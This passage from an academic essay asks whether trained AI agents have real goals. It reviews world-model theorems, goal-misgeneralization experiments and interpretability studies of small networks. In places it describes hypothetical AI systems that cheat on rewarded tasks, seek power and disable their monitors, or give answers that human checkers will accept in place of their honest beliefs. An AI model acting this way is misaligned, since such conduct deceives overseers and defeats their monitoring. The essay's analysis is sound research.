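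Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. Regret is how far an agent's expected outcome falls short of the best possible one. The result applies to agents that know what has changed and must adapt without further training. For small amounts of regret, the possible error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and an optimal agent's model must be exact in almost all environments.

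The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. We can apply the idea to the medical AI by telling it that a randomly chosen fraction q of its patients take the second drug. Among the other patients, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An AI with model B therefore calculates the gap as:

0.2 · (1 − q) − 0.4 · q = 0.2 − 0.6 · q

This is zero when q = 1/3, so the AI will switch to treatment 0 once more than a third of its patients take the drug. With model A, the gap is positive for every q, so the AI will never switch. We could find out which model the AI had by raising q and watching for a switch, without examining its network.

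However, this method requires observers to watch the AI respond to the changed conditions, or at least to know that it responds well. The observers of the original medical AI had no such evidence. The theorem also requires the agent to adapt to changes in every relevant part of its environment. It covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment, such as classifying images, but Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction in 2025.

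*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. Each agent receives a goal as an instruction, which may consist of several subgoals in a fixed order. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

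They show how to extract such a model by giving the agent a series of either-or instructions. Imagine a game with a difficult jump that succeeds 70% of the time, and an agent that can follow instructions. The procedure is:

1. Tell the agent that it can succeed in either of two ways. It can step left first, attempt the jump ten times and land at most r of them, or it can step right first, attempt the jump ten times and land more than r.
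2. Note whether it steps left or right. There is no need to watch the jumps.
3. Repeat this for each value of r, starting from 0, and find the value at which the agent switches from right to left.

An agent will land at most six of the ten jumps about 35% of the time and at most seven about 62% of the time. A perfectly competent agent will therefore step right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. Someone who did not know the chance of landing a jump could infer from this switch that it was roughly 0.7. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at 70 and show the probability to within about 0.01. Repeating the procedure for every situation, action and result would produce a complete world model.

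A less competent agent may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. Richens and colleagues proved that if p is the true probability, the estimate p̂ satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the jump, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 101 would allow an estimate within about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent can achieve deeper goals, even if it often fails. But the theorem gives no useful information about agents that only pursue immediate results, and a separate proof in the paper shows that these agents need no world model.

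Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still extract a model with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The original proof applied to agents that see their whole environment and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomize, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that an agent does well on average over a set of test goals. Its argument treats each either-or instruction as a bet. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and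 the other 20%, an agent that chooses the worse one with probability w succeeds at a rate of 0.8 − 0.6w, which is a relative loss of 0.6w/0.8, or 0.75w. An agent whose loss on this bet is no more than 0.075 can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time, so its choices must reflect which result is more likely.

All these proofs recover the model from what the agent does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to internal structure by proving a result about memory. Suppose a player reaches the same fork in two versions of a game, but the left path is safe in one version and the right path in the other, and only earlier events show which version it is. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the fork with different memories, because otherwise it would make the same choice each time. Under further assumptions, the paper shows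 that someone could decode from the agent's memory how likely each action is to lead to each result. A realist can therefore say that such an agent must have something inside it for an investigator to find.

### Why a world model is not a goal

These theorems give less support to realism about goals. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference about an agent. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. When the agent steps left or right before the jumps, we can interpret its choice only because we assume it is trying to do what we told it. Someone who watches the coin agent knows its behavior in training, but doesn't know its goal and can't give it a new one.

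An instrumentalist can also accept all of these results. Richens and colleagues need only the agent's policy to extract a world model, so their method works without access to the network. They state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. A table like the one in Block's conversation machine, but listing the right first step for every either-or instruction, would contain a world model in this sense even though it would only look up answers. Bellot and colleagues use a causal model to represent how an AI makes decisions, but they too explicitly make no claim about its actual cognitive architecture.

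A realist can reply that an agent's policy depends on its network's activations, so any information in the policy must also be present in the network in some form. Richens and colleagues make this point themselves, and see it as theoretical support for searching for world models inside networks. But researchers can't learn from this argument where to look, or whether what they find will continue to guide the agent in new conditions.

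The theorems also depend on which tasks the agent has mastered. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The coin agent's training, for example, never tested the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall.

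## Experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal

The invented coin game is based on a real experiment in which the agent ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues presented it as one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it to explain the term. Experiments like this one test the realist's first premise on real trained networks.

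### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the far right. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the gaps and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

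They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped further. The researchers then worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed it less often than that. So although "it wants to go right" describes these agents much better than "it wants the coin", the coin may still have influenced them slightly.

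In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner did not always work. To the researchers' surprise, these agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

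In a third experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time, so location could not explain the result. After training, the agent had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines rather than yellow things.

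In the last experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a good strategy was to pick up every key and open chests along the way. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

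Arghal and colleagues found a weaker version of this attraction in a language model navigating a grid. When there was no door to unlock, the model still picked up a key in 17% of runs, though it nearly always reached its goal as well.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing agents, which pursue some reward, with devices, which follow an aimless rule. They use this comparison, taken from a 2018 proposal by Orseau, McGill and Legg, to decide whether a policy that earns low reward in a new environment has misgeneralized its goal. They tested the definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid.

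Each possible reward made a single square the target. The imagined agent usually moved toward its target but sometimes moved at random, and the calculation averaged over possible rates of random movement. A device was a rule that chose a move according to the kind of cell directly ahead, such as an empty cell or a wall. It too sometimes moved at random. The researchers weighted all targets equally and all rules equally.

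They then scored four kinds of path. The scores below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation:

| Path | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
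| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path represents goal misgeneralization. Its two scores differ by 15.9, so with natural logarithms the path is about 8 million (e^15.9) times as probable for an agent as for a device. If an agent and a device were equally likely beforehand, the path almost certainly came from an agent.

The third path represents a capability failure. The device explanation scores better by 3, which makes the path about e³, or 20, times as probable for a device as for an agent. The probability that it came from an agent is therefore roughly 1/21, or 0.05. The published figure is closer to 0.07, but rounding the scores could account for the difference.

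The test explains why an agent that runs competently to the wrong place looks purposeful. Once we have guessed its target, we can predict nearly every step of a direct path there. We can't predict the path nearly as well with a rule that responds only to the next cell, because that rule doesn't include the target's location.

However, these results are weak evidence about the trained networks, because a script produced all four paths, and the researchers designed the second to resemble what they had seen in the maze with the moved cheese. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible prior weights for the possible goals. They therefore base their claim that the CoinRun agent was pursuing a goal on their judgment of its behavior, not on a score.

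The definition has other gaps. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it makes goal-directedness precise but doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Langosco or a co-worker called the definition "flawed in many ways" in a comment on an essay, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. A reward function covers only situations in the agent's environment, but an agent with a model of the wider world might have goals about things outside that environment. The commenter didn't know of any alternative without similarly serious flaws.

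For a realist, the main problem is that the score depends only on the path. Suppose a network stored the correct move for each square and looked it up, like a small version of Block's conversation machine. It would take the same path as a network that represented the corner as its target and planned a route there, so both would get the same score, a 0.9999 probability of being an agent.

### Naming the goal afterwards

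Langosco and colleagues inferred each wrong goal from what the agent did in the new conditions. Even then, more than one goal fitted the CoinRun agent's behavior. It might have been trying to go right or to reach a tall wall, and the researchers had to build levels with a wall it could pass through before they could say it was trying to go right. "It wants to go right" is therefore also an attribution fitted to behavior, but it fits a longer record than "it wants the coin" does.

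The failures were partly expected. In 2019, Evan Hubinger had proposed the maze with the cheese in one corner and Matthew Barnett the keys and chests, both to show how an agent might learn the wrong goal. They could see from the design of the training that it would reward a second goal nearly as well as the intended one. But from this we can conclude only that an agent could learn either goal. In the maze with the yellow line, for example, color and shape were equally good guides to the reward, so the reward gave no reason to expect the agent to follow one rather than the other.

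An instrumentalist can say that the observers of these agents had too little variety in their data. Anyone who had watched the trained CoinRun agent in a few levels with the coin moved would have stopped saying that it wanted the coin. Watching the agent this way changes only what we believe about it, which is all an instrumentalist needs to correct the attribution. The 2% experiment instead changed what the agents learned, by placing coins randomly in training levels.

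A realist will reply that moving the coin did not change the network, so whatever made it run to the right was already there. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* takes a similar view and applies it to the comparison with evolution. It argues that primates never had the goal of leaving descendants, so they did not extend that goal wrongly to a world with condoms. They wanted other things, and pursuing those things had also led them to leave descendants before condoms existed.

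The essay also explains why the difference matters in practice, using the example of two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One really is trying to make people happy, but its concept of happiness would be satisfied by locking them up and giving them opiates. The other has many desires that happen to balance in a way that makes people happy under training conditions. Developers would have to change the first system's concept of happiness to correct it, but they would first have to get the second system to care about one thing in particular.

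A reader defended the term "goal misgeneralization" by saying it refers to a "behavioral goal", one that we ascribe to a system to model its behavior accurately. That is a fair account of how researchers use the term.

Because the term covers only behavior, these experiments can't settle the dispute between realists and strong instrumentalists. They confirm the first premise for trained networks, since two goal attributions that had matched perfectly on the training levels gave opposite predictions in new conditions, and one of those predictions was wrong.

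### A wrong goal or a wrong feature

Shah and colleagues collected more varied examples. In one, an agent gathered apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. It trained in short episodes, during which there were usually still monsters around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Another agent earned a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it became better at chopping, it cut down the forest on which its future reward depended, so its surroundings changed without an experimenter changing them.

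A third agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, even though it lost reward by doing so.

The researchers also tested a language model, DeepMind's Gopher, without training it further. They gave it arithmetic problems containing unknowns, such as x + y − 3. Each example in the prompt showed the model asking for the values of two unknowns and then giving the answer. Gopher asked for the right values when a problem had one or three unknowns. But when a problem had no unknowns, it still asked questions before answering, such as "What's 6?"

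One description of this behavior is that Gopher pursued the goal of asking a question first, instead of the intended goal of working out the answer and asking only what was necessary. Another is that Gopher continued the pattern in its prompt, where every example contained questions. Both descriptions predict the unnecessary question, but their predictions might differ if, for instance, someone told Gopher that it could not ask the user anything. If Gopher had the goal of asking, it might look for somebody else to ask. There would be no reason to expect this if it were continuing a pattern.

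Hadshar (2023) argued in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that all the examples then known showed conclusively only that behavior had misgeneralized, because nobody could establish what goal, if any, the systems had learned. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, made the same point in an interview for the review: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

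Ordinary classifiers give some support to this deflationary reading. A network that is supposed to recognize huskies may instead learn to recognize snow, because most huskies in its training pictures are standing in it. When it then mislabels a husky on grass, we say it learned the wrong feature, and nobody thinks it wants snow. Perhaps the maze agent similarly learned to detect yellow when its designers wanted it to detect lines.

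But detecting yellow would not be enough to get the agent to the gem. The walls were different in every maze, and the route to a target can start by leading away from it, so something in the network had to turn the sight of the gem into a route. The agent could therefore have learned the wrong feature and still have been pursuing something, namely whatever had that feature. The argument is weaker for CoinRun, where an agent could do well without any target by always running right and jumping over obstacles.

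Hadshar describes cases that are harder to classify. In one, a medical system learned that tumors photographed next to a ruler were malignant, a rule that worked well in its training data. On more varied pictures, it would be bad at diagnosis. One could say it was competently detecting rulers, but a doctor would see only a capability failure. Hadshar adds that a system that fails so obviously is unlikely to reach the market, and that the known cases of goal misgeneralization all came from demonstrations, often with crude differences between training and testing.

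The review also replies to its own objection. If a capable system behaves as though it were pursuing the wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it. Whether the system really has that goal doesn't matter for harm it has already caused, but it may matter for predicting what the system will do next. If a guard locked the door to the room with the yellow gem, a system pursuing the gem might look for another way in, whereas one that had merely learned a set of turns would stop at the door.

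Shah and colleagues also mention that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave advice on breaking into a neighbor's house. They call this only a possible example and acknowledge that describing failures as goal misgeneralization does not let anyone predict which goal a system will learn.

### When training permits the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out when training can leave a proxy goal in place. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly might do badly there by the designers' standard. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing, while one with the cheese in the corner is not.

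Suppose that a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels. In a distinguishing level, it can lose at most 1. Its average loss is therefore limited:

average loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

Training almost never finds the best possible policy, and it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within a small amount ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, it may therefore stop at a policy that pursues only the proxy. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, a training run that ends within 0.02 of the best result might have produced an agent that ignores cheese. The theorem shows that this can happen but not that it will, because the researchers made no assumptions about which policies a network tends to learn.

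They recommend training for minimax regret instead, which doesn't require anyone to know the proxy beforehand. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and the agent trains on those. If the agent goes to the corner regardless of the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle do as well as possible in every one, so the smallest achievable worst-case shortfall is zero. If an agent's worst-case shortfall is at most ε, its average shortfall is also at most ε under any mixture of levels, including mixtures absent from training.

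The researchers compared the two approaches in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents that usually found the cheese in a corner learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The keys-and-chests agents also needed about 10%. When the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

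Training against an adversary usually worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. The best version, which could edit levels and knew the highest reward available in each, produced the intended behavior at every share of distinguishing levels above zero that the researchers tried. In practice, an adversary has to estimate the highest available reward. When the same adversary used the highest reward the agent had achieved in a level as its estimate, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done there.

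This approach can correct an agent without anyone attributing a goal to it, which may appeal to an instrumentalist. But it assumes that developers can put the agent into distinguishing situations, or have a program generate them, and that the reward is still correct there. The most dangerous situations are often unavailable for both training and testing.

Sometimes developers also can't tell whether the system has behaved well. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from a set of measurements. The developers want it to report what it believes, including about things they can't check, such as whether the sun was shining at a station that doesn't record sunshine. But it might learn to give whatever answer a human checker would judge true. As long as the people giving feedback are always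 right, both policies produce the same answers and earn the same reward.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that uses only feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A perfect training record therefore does not guarantee that a system is honest. Like the first minimax result, this theorem is about what is possible, and the honest system might still be the more likely outcome.

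### Predicting the goal from the training

If we can't tell from an agent's training behavior which goal it has learned, we might do better by considering how it was trained. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one target throughout, and others switched to a second target halfway. Some also trained with a distracting object that earned no reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent made 100 attempts with each of 276 pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes that no agent had pursued in training.

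Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, so that a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest, and were right in 89.73% of cases. In other words, an agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds usually preferred crosses to diamonds as well.

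This is some evidence against the view that such agents have only learned a wrong feature and have nothing resembling a goal. A single feature detector could explain why an agent goes to crosses, but these agents had orderly preferences across hundreds of choices they had never faced. The evidence is still behavioral, however, and many different mechanisms could produce choices that fit a set of scores like this.

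To predict the preferences from training alone, Brown and Young used a model with one adjustable number for each color and shape. The model simulates an agent's training by raising the numbers for the target's features until the target is valuable enough. Some features are more salient than others, meaning that the agent learns to value them faster. In the simplest version of the model, starting from zero, training on one target gives another object this value:

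value of object = (value of target) × (sum of squared saliences of shared features) / (sum of squared saliences of the target's features)

As an invented example, suppose shapes have a salience of 2, colors have a salience of 1, and training gives a red cross a value of 5. A black cross shares the shape, so its value is 5 × 4/5 = 4. A red diamond shares only the color, so its value is 5 × 1/5 = 1. The model turns this difference of 3 into odds of e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so it predicts that an agent trained on red crosses will nearly always choose a black cross over a red diamond. This preference can't be inferred from behavior in training, because the agent only had red crosses to find.

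The full model also allows training on one feature to affect how much an agent values another. It has 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. It predicted preferences better than random guessing and several variants, such as one that used only the most recent target. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with a single target, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents that had switched targets.

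Agents that had first pursued one object and then another continued to value features of the first, even though those features no longer brought any reward. Two agents could therefore be equally good at finding their current target but choose differently in a new maze because of what they had pursued earlier. Similarly, the length of Adams's rats' training predicted their response to spoiled food better than their lever-pressing did.

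Scores fitted directly to an agent's choices in the new mazes described those choices better than the model could, but they required observations that a developer would like to do without. Brown and Young also chose the model's 57 settings by looking at how other agents behaved in new mazes. Their method can predict an unfamiliar agent's behavior from its training only because they had already tested many similar agents out of distribution. So the results don't simply show that training predicts goals better than behavior does.

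Lessons about one kind of agent may not apply to another. In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than color, while Langosco's agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, even though both teams used the same learning algorithm and networks designed for processing images. A rule about color or shape drawn from one experiment would have led to the wrong prediction in the other. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, all with the same type of network, and they don't claim that their findings about particular features generalize.

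In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where the training was consistent with more than one goal. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another in a particular case. They suspected that subtle details of the environment determined the choice.

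For more capable systems, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests asking which motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that training rewards, since those should be more likely to survive training. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three that would do equally well in training. The AI might want reward for its own sake, it might want power in the long run and seek reward so that its developers will deploy it, or it might have a collection of habits that happen to work on its training tasks.

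All three would lead to the same behavior in training, including cheating on tasks whenever cheating was rewarded. In deployment, an AI that wanted power might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while one with a patchwork of habits would be unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently. The essay adds that an AI's motivations may change as it reflects on them or interacts with other AIs, which selection during training can't explain. A developer who knew exactly what the training had rewarded could therefore narrow down the possibilities but still not know which of these systems they were about to release.

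## Predicting new behavior from the internals of small networks

A developer who can't tell from a system's behavior or training which goal it has learned could look inside it. According to the realist's second premise, evidence about internal structure can show in advance which of several equally good attributions will hold in new conditions. A fair test needs many networks that behave alike on familiar inputs and differently on new ones, and predictions based only on what happens inside each network on familiar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on 270 networks that judge strings of brackets.

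### Counting brackets or matching them

Each network reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. It might learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also pair with an opening bracket that comes before it. If you read a string from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, both rules require the total to finish at 0, but the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below 0.

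For the string "))((())(", the total runs −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The string has four brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule, but it is false under the nesting rule because the total falls below 0. Li and colleagues kept all strings like this out of the training data, where every string satisfied both rules or neither. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. The last column of this table gives a third rule, which looks only at the first bracket and which some networks turned out to follow:

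| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | familiar | true | true | true |
|)))( | familiar | false | false | true |
| ))((())( | new | true | false | false |
|)( | new | true | false | true |

The networks had one, two or three layers. They also differed in their random starting values, the order of their training data and the strength of their weight decay, a penalty that shrinks parameters toward zero during training. All classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly.

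The networks' answers to the new strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks called every new string true, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 networks, all with two or three layers, called at least 90% of the new strings false, as the nesting rule requires. Li and colleagues found clusters in the networks' answers and concluded that a network tends either to follow a rule or not. But only 53% of the networks settled during training into agreeing with one of the two main rules on at least 80% of the new strings.

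### Forecasting the rule from attention

The 270 networks are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which determine how much information to take from each earlier position in the text. These networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket from that marker.

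The researchers looked for attention heads that separated the positions where the running total was below 0 from the rest. In the familiar string "())))(", the total runs 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2. Such a head would give each of the last four brackets more attention than either of the first two, or give each of them less. A head qualified if it made this separation perfectly in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Counting brackets doesn't require this distinction, so the researchers expected networks with qualifying heads to follow the nesting rule.

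Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head called most of the new strings false. The absence of such a head predicted behavior less reliably, because 32% of the networks that called most new strings false did not have one.

This is better than anyone could do from the networks' answers to familiar strings, which were almost identical. But the settings used in training might have predicted the rule just as well. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors, fitting each to some of the networks and testing it on others. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5:

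| Evidence | Other networks with the same training settings available | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already trained and tested similar networks would predict best by ignoring the internals and looking up the settings. Brown and Young were in that position when they predicted their maze agents' preferences from training. But when Li and colleagues withheld every network with a certain combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless for prediction, while attention was still somewhat informative. The second premise needs this kind of evidence, although a score of 0.73 leaves plenty of room for error.

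In a second experiment, training settings could not have helped predict the networks' behavior. Li and colleagues examined 79 networks that turn English statements into questions and that differed almost only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the main clause's auxiliary. These were always the same word in training, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

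In 59 of the networks, the researchers found an early head that usually gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of these networks, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, and 85% of all the networks that did so had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks mostly moved the main auxiliary. Predictions based on the heads would therefore be right about 72% of the time, only slightly better than the 67% from predicting that every network would mostly move the main auxiliary.

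Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a network's internals should meet three scientific standards: they should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behavior. They judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three, and that the study of attention meets none. The bracket experiment suggests that they are too harsh on the last point, at least for small networks when researchers already know which rules to look for.

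### Heads that worked against the rule they predicted

The qualifying heads might predict nesting because they carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a network to see what that part contributes. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, so no head could single out the places where the total was below 0.

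The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more attention to positions below 0. Networks whose heads did this on the new strings followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, so those heads had probably been helping. Other heads favored positions below 0 only if the string also ended below 0. Every new string ends at exactly 0, so these heads favored the other positions there. Networks with this second type of head followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation. These heads were a sign that a network had learned to nest, but they had been interfering with its nesting.

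Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues don't know why the interfering heads exist, but suggest they may be a by-product of learning to nest or may malfunction on new strings.

The reversal depended on how the researchers sorted the heads. It appeared when they sorted them by attention on the new strings, information that nobody making a forecast would have. When they sorted them by attention on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make nesting worse. One reason may be that a quarter of the switching heads began to consistently favor positions below 0 on new strings.

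Ablation can also mislead an investigator who has only familiar inputs. Spreading attention evenly reduced the networks' accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average, but it often changed their answers to new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24), so a part that seems unimportant in every available test may be important in new conditions. In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Those heads helped forecast the networks' behavior, but the networks apparently either did not rely on them or had other parts that could do the same work.

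Li and colleagues, who call their aim instrumentalist, predicted a network's behavior from internal parts that sometimes did nothing to produce it. Parts like that would not meet a realist's standard for a goal. The second premise could therefore be true even when the useful evidence is only a trace of how the network learned.

### A rule that appeared only on new strings

Eighteen networks followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule on new strings. They answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false if it was a closing one. On familiar strings, this rule would get every true string right but only about half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. Yet these networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they must have used something else on those strings.

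Li and colleagues suggest that the cause was a leftover circuit, a group of connected parts that was useful early in training and stayed in the network after something better replaced it. The newer parts overrode this circuit on familiar strings, but it determined the answer on new ones.

Two observations support this explanation. First, all 18 networks had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting. Second, many of these counting networks also seem to have gone through a period of judging new strings by the first bracket. However, the researchers inferred the leftover circuit from behavior and training, and did not locate it inside a network.

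A tester could easily have misidentified these networks. If the only new string in the test had been "))((())(", the networks would have answered false and appeared to understand nesting. An investigator using the attention-based method would have correctly predicted that the one-layer networks would not nest, since none had a qualifying head, but would probably have wrongly expected them to count. So even when a tester has two plausible attributions to choose from, both may be wrong.

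Brown and Young's agents, which still valued features of an earlier target, showed a milder effect of this kind.

The bracket networks follow rules, but it would be a stretch to say they have goals. Butlin's point about image classifiers applies to them, because their answers don't affect what they read next. A network's rule lets us predict its answer to each string, but attributing a goal to a system should also help us predict how it will respond to obstacles. So these experiments support the general idea that internals can reveal what familiar behavior does not, but we need to study agents to find out whether this is also true of goals.

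### The end wall in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin when researchers moved it, has one output called the actor that determines its moves and another called the critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. During training, the program uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Someone looking for the agent's goal would probably start with the critic because, like the part of PlaNet that estimates reward, it rates some situations as better than others.

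Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall at the end, which the coin had always been next to in training.

This suggests that the agent wanted to reach the wall and would stay there. To check, the researchers built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall and fell after it went through. If the agent had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

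The reading of the critic may have been perfectly accurate, but it predicted the agent's behavior poorly. The critic helped shape the actor during training, but the two learned different proxies. After training, the agent's moves come from the actor alone. So a realist need not accept that the agent wanted the wall, since the critic's estimates did not help produce its moves in the test.

We could look for the goal in the actor instead, but the actor may not contain one, since an agent can do well in CoinRun without representing any destination. "It wants to go right" would then summarize the agent's behavior without referring to any particular part of the agent.

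Some attention heads in the bracket networks also predicted behavior well without producing it, but Li and colleagues could check that connection across many networks. An investigator with only one CoinRun agent could not do this, and would need to test whether the agent's moves depended on the critic before using the critic to predict them.

An internal reading can also be as ambiguous as behavior. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "the". In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One unit in the network is active whenever the program chooses the masculine word, but nobody can tell from the training data whether it responds to doctors or to men. Similarly, a unit that was active near the end of every CoinRun training level could represent the coin, the wall or the far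 right. To find out which, investigators must be able to show the network unfamiliar inputs in which these don't occur together, even if they don't let it act on them.

### Changing where the maze agent goes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the part of a network that chooses moves for one of Langosco's maze agents. The agent had trained with cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

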